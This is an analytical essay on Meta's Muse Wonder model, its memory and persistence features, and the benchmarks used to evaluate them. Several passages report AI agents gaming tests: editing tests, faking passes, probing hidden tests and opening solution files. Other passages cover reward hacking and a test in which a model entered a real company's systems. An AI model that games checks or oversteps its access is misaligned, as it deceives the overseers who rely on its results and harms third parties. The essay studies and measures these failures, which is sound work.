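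Many cases in between are harder. A site that limits visitors to ten searches a minute may want to protect its servers, in which case waiting a minute respects the rule and still gets the work done. Opening a second account to avoid the limit would break the rule. An agency that hasn't answered an email hasn't refused anything, so the agent can send a second email, but not a tenth. The agent has to infer what the other person would accept, often from very little text.

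Impossible tasks put particular pressure on an agent because honest persistence can't succeed, and an agent trained only to finish may produce something that looks finished but isn't. The best answer is to say that the task is impossible and ask what can change. The Rundown University's workshop-planning test, for instance, ends with a request that no plan can satisfy, to see whether the agent responds this way.

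Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied this behaviour in *ImpossibleBench*. They took existing coding tasks and altered the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. An agent could pass the tests only by breaking the instructions, so its pass rate measured cheating. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that made different values compare as equal. The wording of the prompt and the agent's access to the tests both affected how often it cheated, which suggests that a harness can reduce the problem without changing the model.

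Reinforcement learning can encourage such cheating by accident. Suppose a fake solution to an impossible task passes the scoring program's checks 30% of the time. If the program gives 1 for an apparent success and 0 for anything else, faking scores 0.3 on average, and an honest report that the task is impossible scores 0. Training therefore pushes the model towards faking. Developers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

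Rewarding every honest report of failure would discourage cheating, but it would also discourage persistence. If each report earned half the reward for success, the model would do better to give up on any task it had less than a 50% chance of completing. A better scheme rewards the report only when the task is impossible, and subtracts points when a check finds that the model faked a result. The developer can do this in a simulation because it built the obstacles and knows which ones have a legitimate solution. The solvable and unsolvable tasks must look alike at first, or the model may learn to recognise the impossible ones by their style.

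### Asking at the right moment

A clarifying question is worthwhile when a wrong guess would cause more trouble than the question. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Ines can't attend on Wednesday at six, and rearranging the viewing would take her 30 minutes. She would lose an average of six minutes if the agent booked without asking, while answering a question takes perhaps half a minute, so the agent should ask. It shouldn't ask which map to use when checking the distance to her office, because a poor choice does almost no harm and the agent can correct it by itself.

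Check-ins depend more on whether the agent can undo the action. It can cancel a viewing, so it might book one and tell Ines afterwards. She may not get a deposit back, so the agent should confirm the amount and the recipient with her, even if it is almost certain that she would agree. Meta's phrase "important actions" would naturally cover a payment. It is less clear whether the phrase covers an email to a landlord, which costs nothing but can't be taken back.

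If an agent asked for approval at each of 50 steps, Ines would soon approve without reading, and her approval would do little to protect her. The agent can save her time by collecting small questions into one message and working on other parts of the job while it waits. An agent that works overnight will often wait hours for an answer, and it should not treat the lack of a reply as permission.

The harness can enforce some of these pauses. For example, it can block a payment until the user presses a button, whatever text the model produces. Such a rule is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but it covers only the few actions that a developer can name in advance. For other harmful actions, the model still has to recognise that it should ask.

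### What Meta has said about limits on persistence

On launch day, Fried reported that Meta had strengthened safeguards against cyber and biological misuse and protections for personal information. Safeguards against misuse deal mainly with harmful requests from users. They apply less when the agent itself picks a harmful way to carry out an ordinary request, such as booking a viewing.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* addresses the problem more directly, in a related model. It covers reward hacking, instruction hierarchy (whose instructions the model follows when they conflict) and intent ambiguity (when a request could mean more than one thing). These correspond fairly well to cheating, respecting limits and asking for clarification, so Meta was examining all three before it introduced the name Active Focus. However, the report concerns the first Muse Spark, and a later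 model with more training on long tasks could behave better or worse.

*Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the model card for a smaller relative, suggests how Meta trains for restraint. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) describes Glimmer as a distilled model, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate a larger one, and says that Meta released its weights. The card lists worked examples of safe behaviour, including how to handle permissions and the limits of tool use, and reinforcement learning that penalizes policy violations and rewards helpful answers to legitimate requests. It also advertises recovery from failure on long tasks. Meta therefore trained at least one Muse model both to persist and to respect permissions. It probably did at least as much for Muse Wonder, but the card is not evidence about that model.

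Most safety tests measure what a model can do, but PropensityBench, which Furong Huang of the University of Maryland helped to lead, measures what it tends to do. The test gives a model simulated access to risky tools and records whether it uses them. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* gives the examples of overriding an industrial safety warning and hacking a competitor's network. The researchers ran the test on Muse Spark. For Active Focus, the most informative version would make the safe tools fail repeatedly and record whether the model turned to the risky ones.

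One incident shows why the question matters in practice. In August 2026, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta model had entered a real company's systems during a test, which Meta confirmed. Meta had assessed the model, Muse Spark 1.1, for several catastrophic risks, including cybersecurity, according to the company's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

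The incident happened about two months before Meta released Muse Wonder and involved a different model, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to Active Focus. A model can also reach a real system because the people running the test failed to isolate it properly, or because its instructions did not make clear what was off limits. Excessive persistence would be the more likely explanation if the model had recognised a boundary and then looked for a way past it.

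## Meta's benchmark results for memory and persistence

Meta measures the two abilities with three benchmarks: MemoryBench for Active Memory, FocusBench for Active Focus, and SWE-Marathon for sustained work on long software projects. MemoryBench is an internal Meta test. Outside researchers created SWE-Marathon and published its methods, so it is by far the best documented of the three. In its account of Active Focus, Meta names FocusBench but gives no other details about it.

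Meta's published scores come from a table comparing five models on fourteen tests. PyTorchKR checked the launch post against the 13-page model card and counted nine tests of personal and workplace agents, four of coding, and one general index. A Muse Wonder model comes first on seven tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 comes first on six of the other seven.

In The Stochastic Parrot's row-by-row comparison with Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder Full wins eight rows and loses six, while the standard model wins five and loses nine. Full's scores come from the "max" setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons in text before it acts. Developers can also choose "max" for the standard model, but that does not give them Full, so they can't reproduce Full's results through the API.

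Meta cautions in the model card that it did not evaluate the models in every language in their training data, and that performance may drop outside the languages they support strongly. This matters for a personal agent because people tell it about their lives in whatever language they speak at home.

### MemoryBench

The standard model and Full score almost the same on MemoryBench, and both are ahead of the three rival models in Meta's table.

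| Model | MemoryBench score | Failures per 100 items, if the score is a pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 85.6 | 14.4 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 85.5 | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.4 | 18.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.0 | 21.0 |

If the scores are pass rates, Muse Wonder fails about 22% less often than Opus 5.5. A user would probably notice the difference over a few months, though the agent would still fail about one time in seven. The two Muse Wonder models tied, so whatever makes Full stronger at coding doesn't seem to help it remember. On this evidence, nobody needs the $50 plan for memory.

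Meta's passage on Active Memory includes no example of a MemoryBench task. Tests of memory in chat assistants usually give a model a long history of conversations, then a question about something in it. The questions can require different abilities. An easy question about Ines would be what her rent limit is. A harder one would be which flats suit her, which requires facts from several conversations. Another might be whether she lives with a dog, since the answer changed during the year. A good test also includes questions that the history doesn't answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer.

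A single overall score doesn't show how a model does on each kind of question. If only a tenth of the questions involved facts that had changed, a model could score 85% by finding nearly all the other facts while getting most of the changed ones wrong. That would be a serious weakness in a personal agent, since users rarely notice such errors.

Answering questions about past information is also different from using that information. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) criticizes most memory benchmarks as "just retrieval tests", such as fetching a name from 50 turns earlier. An agent can pass these tests and still do its job no better. Meta's definition of Active Memory sets a higher standard than retrieval. If MemoryBench asks direct questions, it doesn't test whether a model notices that it needs to search, because the question itself prompts the search.

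It is also unclear what software the models used. If Meta gave all five models the same memory store and search tool, the scores reflect how well each model used them. If each model used its own company's memory system, the scores reflect the whole product. If Meta instead put the full history in the context window, the test measures how well the models read a long text, and developers can learn little from it about retrieval from a store.

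### How much the missing item count matters

Without an item count for MemoryBench, nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 might be luck.

Suppose that each score is the share of *n* items a model passed, and treat the two models' results as independent. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the gap between the scores, is

SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

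where *p*₁ is 0.856 for Muse Wonder and *p*₂ is 0.815 for Opus 5.5. With 200 items, this gives √(0.123/200 + 0.151/200), or 3.7 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the range of true leads that fit the result at the usual 95% level, which is about two standard errors either way.

| Number of items | Standard error of the lead | Plausible range for the true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.7 points | −3.2 to 11.4 points |
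| 500 | 2.3 points | −0.5 to 8.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 0.9 to 7.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1.2 points | 1.8 to 6.4 points |

With 200 items, Opus 5.5 could easily be the better model. The lead over Opus 5.5 becomes statistically distinguishable from zero at roughly 630 items. The 0.1-point difference between Muse Wonder and Full is too small to distinguish from chance at any of these sizes.

Scores that round to 85.6 and 85.5 are less than 0.2 points apart. If a model passes or fails each item, one item is worth 100/*n* points, so a gap that small requires more than 500 items. Either MemoryBench has more than 500 items, or Meta awarded partial credit or averaged several runs. If Meta ran 200 items five times each, for example, the standard error would fall between the figures for 200 and 1,000 items, because repeating an item adds less information than testing a new one.

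Meta could make the comparison more precise without adding any items, because all the models presumably took the same test. Two models tend to fail on the same hard items, and those items don't help to separate them. Only the items that one model passed and the other failed matter. If *b* items went to Muse Wonder alone and *c* to Opus 5.5 alone, then

SE = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

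On a test of 1,000 items, Muse Wonder would have passed 856 and Opus 5.5 would have passed 815. If 80 of those items were passed only by Muse Wonder and 39 only by Opus 5.5, comparing the models item by item would reduce the standard error of the lead from 1.7 to 1.1 percentage points and narrow its plausible range to between 2.0 and 6.2 points. For each rival, Meta would have to publish only the number of items that Muse Wonder alone passed (*b*), the number that the rival alone passed (*c*) and the total number of items (*n*), which would reveal nothing about the items themselves.

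Meta has an advantage because it wrote MemoryBench itself, and adding more items would not remove it. If Meta developed the benchmark alongside its training, as it did with the tests for the Muse agent, its models may have practised the same kind of task, even if they never saw the test items. Anthropic and OpenAI had no such opportunity. Meta's lead on MemoryBench could then be real but smaller on memory tasks that another company chose.

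### FocusBench

Meta uses FocusBench to evaluate "focus", which it distinguishes from "sustained execution". Its passage on Active Focus doesn't give a sample task, the number of tasks, the scoring rule or a score, and it doesn't say who created the test. FocusBench may be another internal test like MemoryBench, but this is a guess based on the similar names. Two days later, 虎嗅网 reviewed the launch results and gave figures for long coding projects, legal work and office workflows, but none for FocusBench.

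Since Meta separates focus from sustained execution, FocusBench probably involves more than long tasks. It might include obstacles, distractions, or changes to the request halfway through. These would test different parts of Active Focus, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing which ones the benchmark includes.

The scoring matters even more, because the two halves of Active Focus, persisting and consulting the user, can conflict. Imagine a test with 100 tasks and two agents that both score 60%:

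| Type of task | Number of tasks | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first method fails and another one works | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| The request is unclear and the agent should ask | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| The user has ruled out the only method that works, and the agent should stop | 20 | 2 | 10 |

Agent A is very good at getting round obstacles, but it disregards the user's decision in 18 cases out of 20. Agent B gives up on many tasks it could have finished. Hardly anyone would trust them equally with a bank account. But if FocusBench contains only tasks where the agent should get round an obstacle, Agent A scores 90% and Agent B 60%, which makes the more dangerous agent look much better. Meta would therefore need to report those tasks separately from tasks where the agent should accept the user's decision.

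The test's setup would also affect the result. Clarifying questions need someone to answer them, usually another language model playing the user, and if that model answers too generously, asking looks more useful than it is. A step limit lowers the scores of agents that try many alternatives, but without a limit, an agent can score well by spending $30 on a $5 problem.

### What SWE-Marathon asks of an agent

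In June, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 large programming projects. Many of the researchers work at a company called Abundant, and the others work at universities and other companies. They estimate that a human expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each project. The agent gets two to ten hours, depending on the project, and is not told the limit.

Eight projects involve rebuilding existing software, such as writing a C compiler in the Rust programming language. Five require building working copies of commercial products, including Slack and Excel. Another five are machine-learning tasks, like training a small language model to a required quality, and the last two are optimization problems.

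An agent starts with written instructions and a prepared computer environment. In most projects, it can also run some visible tests while it works. When it finishes or runs out of time, hidden tests check the files it leaves. For the C compiler, they compare the compiler's results with those of gcc, a standard compiler, in 896 cases. For the copy of Slack, they include 129 checks of the programming interface and 3 of crash recovery. A separate AI agent also uses the finished product on screen, as a person would, and the project's score is the lower of the automatic and on-screen results.

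The main measure is the share of attempts that pass. An agent that builds most of a good compiler but fails the final tests gets the same score as one that builds nothing. This makes the benchmark hard and means that small improvements in reliability can raise the score a lot.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each project, for 1,300 attempts in total. No combination passed more than 30%. In the talk *SWE-Marathon*, Desai put the best rate at 26%. The tested models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the autumn 2026 models have roughly doubled the record in a few months. An average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, and a full set of attempts costs tens of thousands of dollars.

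### Two scores for Muse Wonder Full

The table in Meta's launch post gives Muse Wonder Full 57.5% on SWE-Marathon, Claude Opus 5.5 46.3% and GPT-6 Astra 42.5%. PyTorchKR reported on 13 October that Full led the benchmark's public leaderboard by only 1.8 points, with 53.1% to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 51.3%. Meta's table omits Sonnet 5.5, which makes Full's lead over its nearest rival look like 11 points.

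Meta does not seem to have explained why its figure for Full is 4.4 points higher than the leaderboard's, but if Meta used all 20 projects and counted each attempt as a pass or a fail, the two figures very likely come from different sets of attempts. Meta's three scores fit four attempts per project, or 80 in total, since 46, 37 and 34 passes give 57.5%, 46.25% and 42.5%, which match the scores after rounding. Five attempts per project, the number in the original paper, could not produce 57.5%, because every score out of 100 attempts is a whole number. The leaderboard's 53.1% cannot come from 80 attempts, since 42 passes make 52.5% and 43 make 53.75%.

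Chance could then account for the whole gap. A score of 57.5% from 80 attempts has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a second set of attempts by the same model could easily score 4 or 5 points lower. Desai and colleagues warn that one or two attempts per project can't separate systems with similar scores, because small accidents early in a run affect the hours of work that follow. Differences in settings or harness version may also have contributed.

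The same calculation gives a standard error of 7.8 points for Full's 11.2-point lead over Opus 5.5. If each model made 100 attempts on the leaderboard, the standard error for Full's 1.8-point lead over Sonnet 5.5 is about 7 points, so the two are effectively tied.

The formula treats every attempt as a draw from a large pool of projects, but Full and Opus 5.5 worked on the same 20. If Full always passed 8 of them, never passed 5, and passed the other 7 half the time, it would also average 57.5%. Repeating the test would then move its score by only about 3.3 points, because the results on 13 projects would never change. If Opus 5.5 is similarly consistent, the standard error of Full's lead falls to 4.7 points, and Full is probably better on these 20 projects. It is much less certain that Full is better at long software projects in general, because 20 is a small sample.

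### The effect of the harness

The models in Meta's table did not all run under the same conditions. 虎嗅网, citing the model card, notes that GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. It argues that SWE-Marathon therefore compares whole systems of model and harness, and that a good harness may matter more than the model.

The original paper supports at least the first part of this argument. Desai and colleagues ran some models in both their maker's harness and Terminus 2, a simple open-source harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 4.8 million tokens per attempt in Codex, twelve times the 0.4 million it used in Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.7 used 21.9 million in Claude Code and 4.4 million in Terminus 2. The harness apparently also affects how a model fails, since cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex.

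Comparing whole systems is reasonable for someone choosing a coding agent, because customers can use Muse Wonder Full only inside Muse Code. Such comparisons are weaker evidence for claims about Active Focus, which Meta presents as an ability of the model. A harness can produce much of what looks like persistence by restarting a stalled model, restating the goal or preventing the model from stopping before the tests pass.

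Terminus 2 is a partial solution because it gives every model the same tools and instructions. Outside researchers could run the standard Muse Wonder in it through the API, but they could only run Full if Meta gave them access.

### What persistence contributes to a SWE-Marathon score

Desai and colleagues also studied why agents fail by having GPT-5.5 read the records of failed attempts from ten of the projects and assign each attempt a main cause. After they removed crashes and unclear cases, 526 failures remained.

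| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted software did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

Only the 7.6% of cases in which the agent stopped too early are clear failures of persistence. In many of the others, the agent kept working but wrote faulty software or used its time badly. In 524 of the 526 failures, the agent also showed some weakness in checking its work, so better testing might have revealed the fault before submission. A model could therefore score much higher on SWE-Marathon by programming better or testing more carefully, without changing how it responds to setbacks.

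Attempts that used more tokens did not have better results either. Within each project, the fifth of attempts that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Some agents got stuck in loops, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% among attempts with the least repetition to 3.2% among those with the most. This is partly because agents are more likely to repeat themselves when they are already stuck. Still, one would expect this pattern if persistence is useful because agents change their method.

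Researchers could learn much more about Active Focus from the records than from the final score. They could measure how often Muse Wonder Full repeats a failed action, how soon it changes its approach, and how often the new approach works. These figures would be comparable with those Desai and colleagues published for older models.

In 13.8% of the 1,300 attempts, the agent appeared to start cheating, for example by probing the hidden tests or opening a solution file. In 10.2%, it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to bypass the tests. This rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The checks caught every such submission, so none passed, though the researchers say the checks would miss cheating that leaves no trace. A low bypass rate for Muse Wonder Full would be good evidence that Meta had taught it to persist without breaking rules, which a high score alone would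 not show.

The benchmark tests only part of each feature. The agents work alone, so it does not measure whether they ask well-timed questions or check in before important actions. Each attempt starts with no earlier conversations to remember, but long attempts do require memory within the task because the harness has to summarize their history. None of the 71 scored attempts in which Terminus 2 had summarized the history passed, compared with 8.9% of the attempts without a summary. Longer attempts tend to be the ones already going badly, so the summaries may not have caused the failures.

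### Testing the features separately

Measuring what Active Memory or Active Focus adds would require comparing the same model with and without it, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Meta compares Muse Wonder with other companies' models, which differ from it in size, training data and harness as well as in memory and persistence. Comparing it with Muse Spark 1.3 would have a similar problem, because Meta changed both pretraining and reinforcement learning between the two.

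Memory is the easier feature to isolate. A researcher can give the model a set of tasks that depend on earlier conversations, first with a full memory store and then with an empty one. The difference in success rate shows how much the whole memory system contributes. The researcher then connects another model to the same store to see how much of that contribution comes from Muse Wonder's training. Microsoft designed STATE-Bench to work with any memory system and to measure how memory affects an agent's work, so it may be a suitable starting point.

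There is no obvious way to turn Active Focus off, since Meta presumably trained it into the model's weights. Meta could compare two versions of Muse Wonder, one trained on long tasks with obstacles and one given the same amount of training on other tasks. Outsiders could run a cruder test with a harness that ends the task after the first failed action, then allows two failures, then five, and measure how much the success rate rises each time. If Muse Wonder improves more with the extra chances than a rival with the same first-attempt success rate, it is better at recovering from failures.

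Meta also presents the features as working together, and that claim needs all four combinations. Suppose a model completes 40% of personal tasks with neither feature, 50% with memory alone, 48% with the training for persistence alone, and 66% with both. Separately the features add 10 and 8 points, which would make 58%, so the other 8 points come from the combination:

66 − 50 − 48 + 40 = 8

The researcher could not be confident of detecting an effect of that size with 500 different tasks in each of the four conditions, because its standard error would be about 4.5 points. Using the same tasks in every condition would help, for the same reason it helps on MemoryBench.

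## Outside tests and the response to the launch

Outsiders began testing Muse Wonder on the day Meta released it. Hardly any of them examined memory or persistence, and the tests that came closest were small.

### A workshop plan with no spare minutes

The Rundown University gave the standard Muse Wonder a brief for an invented company workshop. Twenty-four people would meet on 22 October in a room booked from nine until noon. The model had to schedule six activities, each once and at full length, with no overlaps.

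| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Welcome | 15 |
| Facilitator demo | 45 |
| Hands-on practice | 60 |
| Break | 15 |
| Group review | 30 |
| Wrap-up | 15 |
| Total | 180 |

The activities fill the three hours exactly, so the model can choose only their order. Since the welcome must come first, 120 orders remain (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) before any other rule applies. Anyone can check the answer by hand. The tight schedule also makes it easy to create an impossible version, because no order would work if the room opened five minutes late.

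The second prompt changed the attendance, and the third changed the schedule so that the original plan became impossible. Muse Wonder, running in Muse Code at the "High" effort setting, passed the checks on all three prompts.

This is modest evidence for part of Active Focus, since the model adapted to new information and did not pretend that an impossible plan would work. But a model that passes such checks only 80% of the time would pass three in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). No other model took the test, so it doesn't show whether Muse Wonder does better than its rivals. The model also used no tools, so no tool call could fail. It could find the conflict by adding up minutes, whereas an agent on the web often learns that a task is impossible only after several failed attempts.

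The exercise did not test Active Memory. All three prompts were in one conversation, so the brief was still in the context window when the model received the changes. The Rundown University says this, and adds that the exercise doesn't measure work lasting hours. To test memory, a tester could give the brief in one conversation and the changes in another a week later, using a product that has a memory store.

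### A memory test that every model passed

The Stochastic Parrot, a site run by AI models, tried to test recall directly within a day of the launch. It sends prompts only through services that agree not to keep them, so its software blocked the call to Muse Wonder, which would have broken that rule. Four other models took the 24-item test: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four scored 24 out of 24, so the site said the result did not rank them.

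When every model gets full marks, the test is too easy to show where any of them would start to fail. If a model passes each item independently with probability *p*, its chance of a perfect score on *n* items is *pⁿ*.

| True pass rate | Chance of 24 out of 24 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 79% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 81.5% | 0.7% |

A perfect score therefore fits any true pass rate from about 88% upwards, at the 95% confidence level, so it can hide differences a user would care about. A model with a 95% pass rate fails five times as often as one with a 99% pass rate, yet both would get perfect scores in about 23% of such tests.

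The last row shows why the result doesn't contradict Meta's chart either. Opus 5.5 scored 81.5 on MemoryBench. If that is a pass rate and the 24 items had been as hard as MemoryBench's, Opus 5.5 would have had less than a 1% chance of passing all 24. The Stochastic Parrot's items were almost certainly much easier, and Muse Wonder would probably have passed them all too. To distinguish between the models, the site would need items that some of them fail, such as questions about facts that changed several times.

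### Everyday setbacks before Muse Wonder

Two journalists described ordinary use of the Muse agent shortly before the new model launched. Neither tested Muse Wonder, Active Memory or Active Focus, but their accounts include the kinds of problems that the two features should reduce.

Wright (2026) used the free version for three jobs in *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel*, published in Gizmodo on the morning of 12 October, hours before most coverage of Muse Wonder. For the first job, Muse found a Midtown Manhattan restaurant with a table for two at six, booked it and put it in the calendar. But the menu cost considerably more than the budget Wright had set as part of the same job. Better retrieval from old conversations would not fix this error, because the agent had just received the limit it failed to apply.

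The second job was to recover the cost of late-night rides home after delayed flights. Muse wrote good emails from Wright's receipts, but the airlines did not accept refund requests by email. Muse put this information only inside one of the drafts, with an instruction for Wright to paste the text into the airlines' websites. An agent with strong Active Focus would have filled in the web forms, or at least put the problem at the top of its message.

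Booking flights went worst. Muse couldn't connect directly to Expedia, and Wright had to keep scrolling back through a long conversation to compare itineraries. United Airlines prohibits bots on its website, so Wright had to take over the browser. United's site then rejected the login details Wright typed into Muse's browser window, and Wright finished the booking without Muse.

More persistence would not have solved the United problem. A month later, the airline announced a ban on bookings by AI agents (Dellinger, 2026, *The AI Agents Can't Find Anyone to Help Yet*). United cited privacy and the risk of unwanted transactions. It also pointed out that an agent can't declare that a passenger's bags contain no explosives or other banned items, and letting one do so might break federal rules. Amazon had already banned Muse from its store in September. A better model can help only by recognising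 such a ban early and telling the user before they spend half an hour on the task.

Radochia (2026), who writes for Android Authority, had a much better experience in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*. Radochia set Muse to search eBay twice a day for vintage electronics. The first list was disappointing, with items in poor condition or of the wrong kind. Radochia then asked for only "Buy It Now" listings for items that were new in box or in excellent condition, with the newest first. From then on the search "worked perfectly" and saved Radochia about 30 minutes a night. Muse also found an important message that Radochia had missed in a crowded inbox, and kept track of the replies.

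The eBay search involved a simple kind of memory, because Muse applied the corrected instructions on later days. But a harness can do this by storing the instructions with the scheduled task and loading them on every run, so the model doesn't have to detect that an old fact has become relevant. The recovery also depended on Radochia seeing what was wrong and explaining it. With good Active Focus, the agent might have asked about condition before its first search.

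The two accounts probably differ largely because the jobs were different. A poor eBay list does no harm and the user can correct it the next day, while a dinner reservation or a flight has to be right the first time. Radochia's jobs were also mostly reading, which websites block less often than purchases.

### The dispute over training to benchmarks

Within days of the launch, some developers were calling Muse Wonder "benchmaxxed", meaning that Meta had trained it to score well on popular tests without making it as capable in general. Much of the argument started with a picture of a lava lamp. Developers often test new models by asking for a program that draws something, because anyone can judge the result. *亚历山大王首次自曝*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes Muse Wonder's attempt as a red cylinder, with no lamp, glass or lava. It also quotes a user called Token Gremlin,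 who found the model terrible at Three.js, a code library for 3D graphics in web browsers. Even a simple copy of Minecraft came out badly.

Alexandr Wang replied on X that Meta had aimed to build a model that helps real people with real tasks, and had concentrated on work that looks less impressive on social media. 华尔街见闻 took this as a polite admission of weakness. The Chinese technology outlet 雷锋网 reported in *Muse Wonder 建模大翻车* (2026) that Meta acknowledged the model's weakness in 3D work and that Elon Musk mocked Wang's defence.

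Wang's reply fits poorly with Meta's launch post, which includes a demonstration of a playable 3D kitchen game that Muse Wonder built from images. That demonstration gave developers good reason to try making 3D games with the model.

Still, bad graphics are weak evidence of training to benchmarks. A model can be poor at 3D work because its developer focused on other skills, as Wang says Meta did. Critics also choose which failures to post, so a few bad pictures don't show how often the model produces them. A better test would compare the model's score on a well-known benchmark with its score on new, unpublished tasks that require the same skill. If Muse Wonder matched its rivals on the benchmark but did much worse than them on the new tasks, the critics would have strong evidence.

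The lava lamp test is barely relevant to Active Memory, since drawing a lava lamp requires no knowledge of the user. It could test Active Focus if the harness showed the model its own picture and let it try again. Muse Wonder accepts images, so it should then be able to recognize that a red cylinder is not a lava lamp, and stopping at that picture would mean it had failed to detect its mistake. If the developers instead asked for a program and judged the first answer, the model had no chance to correct it.

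### Meta's comparison on unfamiliar tasks

Meta anticipated the accusation of "benchmaxxing" and used the word in its launch post to introduce a comparison of Muse Wonder Full and Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in post-training and tasks it had not. Meta ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted the scores on the two sets of tasks against each other.

Both models improved on the unfamiliar tasks at a similar rate as they used more computation, but Full stayed above Spark's trend. If that trend is a straight line, the size of Full's advantage is

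*d* = *y* − (*a* + *bx*)

where *x* is Full's score on the targeted tasks, *y* is its score on the others, and *a* and *b* describe Spark's line.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Spark scores 50, 60 and 70 on the targeted tasks at three effort levels, and 40, 46 and 52 on the other tasks. Each extra point on the targeted tasks goes with 0.6 points on the other tasks. If Full scores 80 on the targeted tasks, Spark's trend predicts 58 on the other tasks. A score of 62 would put Full 4 points above the trend. If Meta had taught Full the targeted tasks more narrowly than it taught Spark, one would expect Full to fall below the trend.

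This is better evidence about training to benchmarks than the lava lamp, because it covers a set of tasks rather than a few chosen failures. Its main weakness is that it compares Full only with Spark, another Meta model. If Meta had already trained Spark too narrowly, Full could beat Spark's trend and still be narrower than Claude or GPT. Adding rival models to the plot would not settle this, since Meta may have targeted different tasks than Anthropic and OpenAI did.

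Meta also chose the tasks in both groups, and the tasks it did not target may resemble those it did. A good average can hide individual weaknesses, including the one in 3D graphics. Meta plotted results for Full, but the developers who complained about the API were using the standard model.

The comparison has no separate score for recovery from setbacks, so it provides little evidence about Active Focus. Full may have done better on new tasks because it has more knowledge or makes fewer mistakes in the first place. The comparison provides even less evidence about Active Memory unless some of the tasks depended on earlier conversations.

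### The Artificial Analysis index

The most widely quoted outside score comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Full scored 56 at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. The standard model scored 52, according to 华尔街见闻. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version on 27 October. Muse Wonder scored 44 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), published on 9 November.

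| Model | Index at Muse Wonder's launch | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 or lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Muse Wonder | 52 | 44 |

The limit for Full follows from the ranking. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places when the new index came out, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with a score of 50.

The two versions of the index contain different tests, so the fall from 52 to 44 does not mean that Muse Wonder got worse. The older Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 at the start of September, higher than Muse Wonder Full, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). That score predates two new versions of the index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists on 4 and 7 September, so it does not show that the older model is better.

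Comparing models on the same version of the index is more informative. Muse Wonder was 1 point behind GPT-6 Astra on the old index and 13 points behind on the new one. At first sight, this supports the critics, because tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the new index's weight, and a model trained to do well on popular benchmarks should do worse on those tests.

The new scores make the accusation more plausible but don't settle it, because there are other explanations. The new version gives science a quarter of the weight, and Meta mostly advertises Muse Wonder for agent work and coding. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model also grew, from 3 points to 12, so Muse Wonder was not the only model to lose ground to Anthropic and OpenAI. Full also has the highest score of any model on GDP.pdf, one of the knowledge-work tests, with 33%.

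About 40% of the new index could partly reflect persistence. FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% and consists of 132 changes to real software projects. A model passes only if the project's maintainer would accept its change. Two other tests, worth 25% together, require agents to complete technical or scientific work in a terminal. An agent that can't recover from errors would do badly on all three. Artificial Analysis also runs every model on FrontierCode in the same harness, which avoids one of the problems with Meta's comparison on SWE-Marathon. But the overall score also includes tests of physics and general knowledge, so it can't show how much recovery contributed.

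The index covers memory even less, because none of its nine tests requires a model to recall a fact from an earlier conversation. The new version also dropped AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. In early September, Artificial Analysis had removed a banking test from a family of benchmarks in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Such tests come closer than most coding tasks to measuring when an agent should ask a question.

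One result suggests that Muse Wonder's advantages over the smaller Muse Ember don't extend to all agent work. Both models scored 68.1% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of agents on office work. Across the whole index, Muse Wonder scored 8 points higher but cost $6.95 per task, about fifty times as much as Ember. For routine automation, a user might gain little from paying for the larger model.

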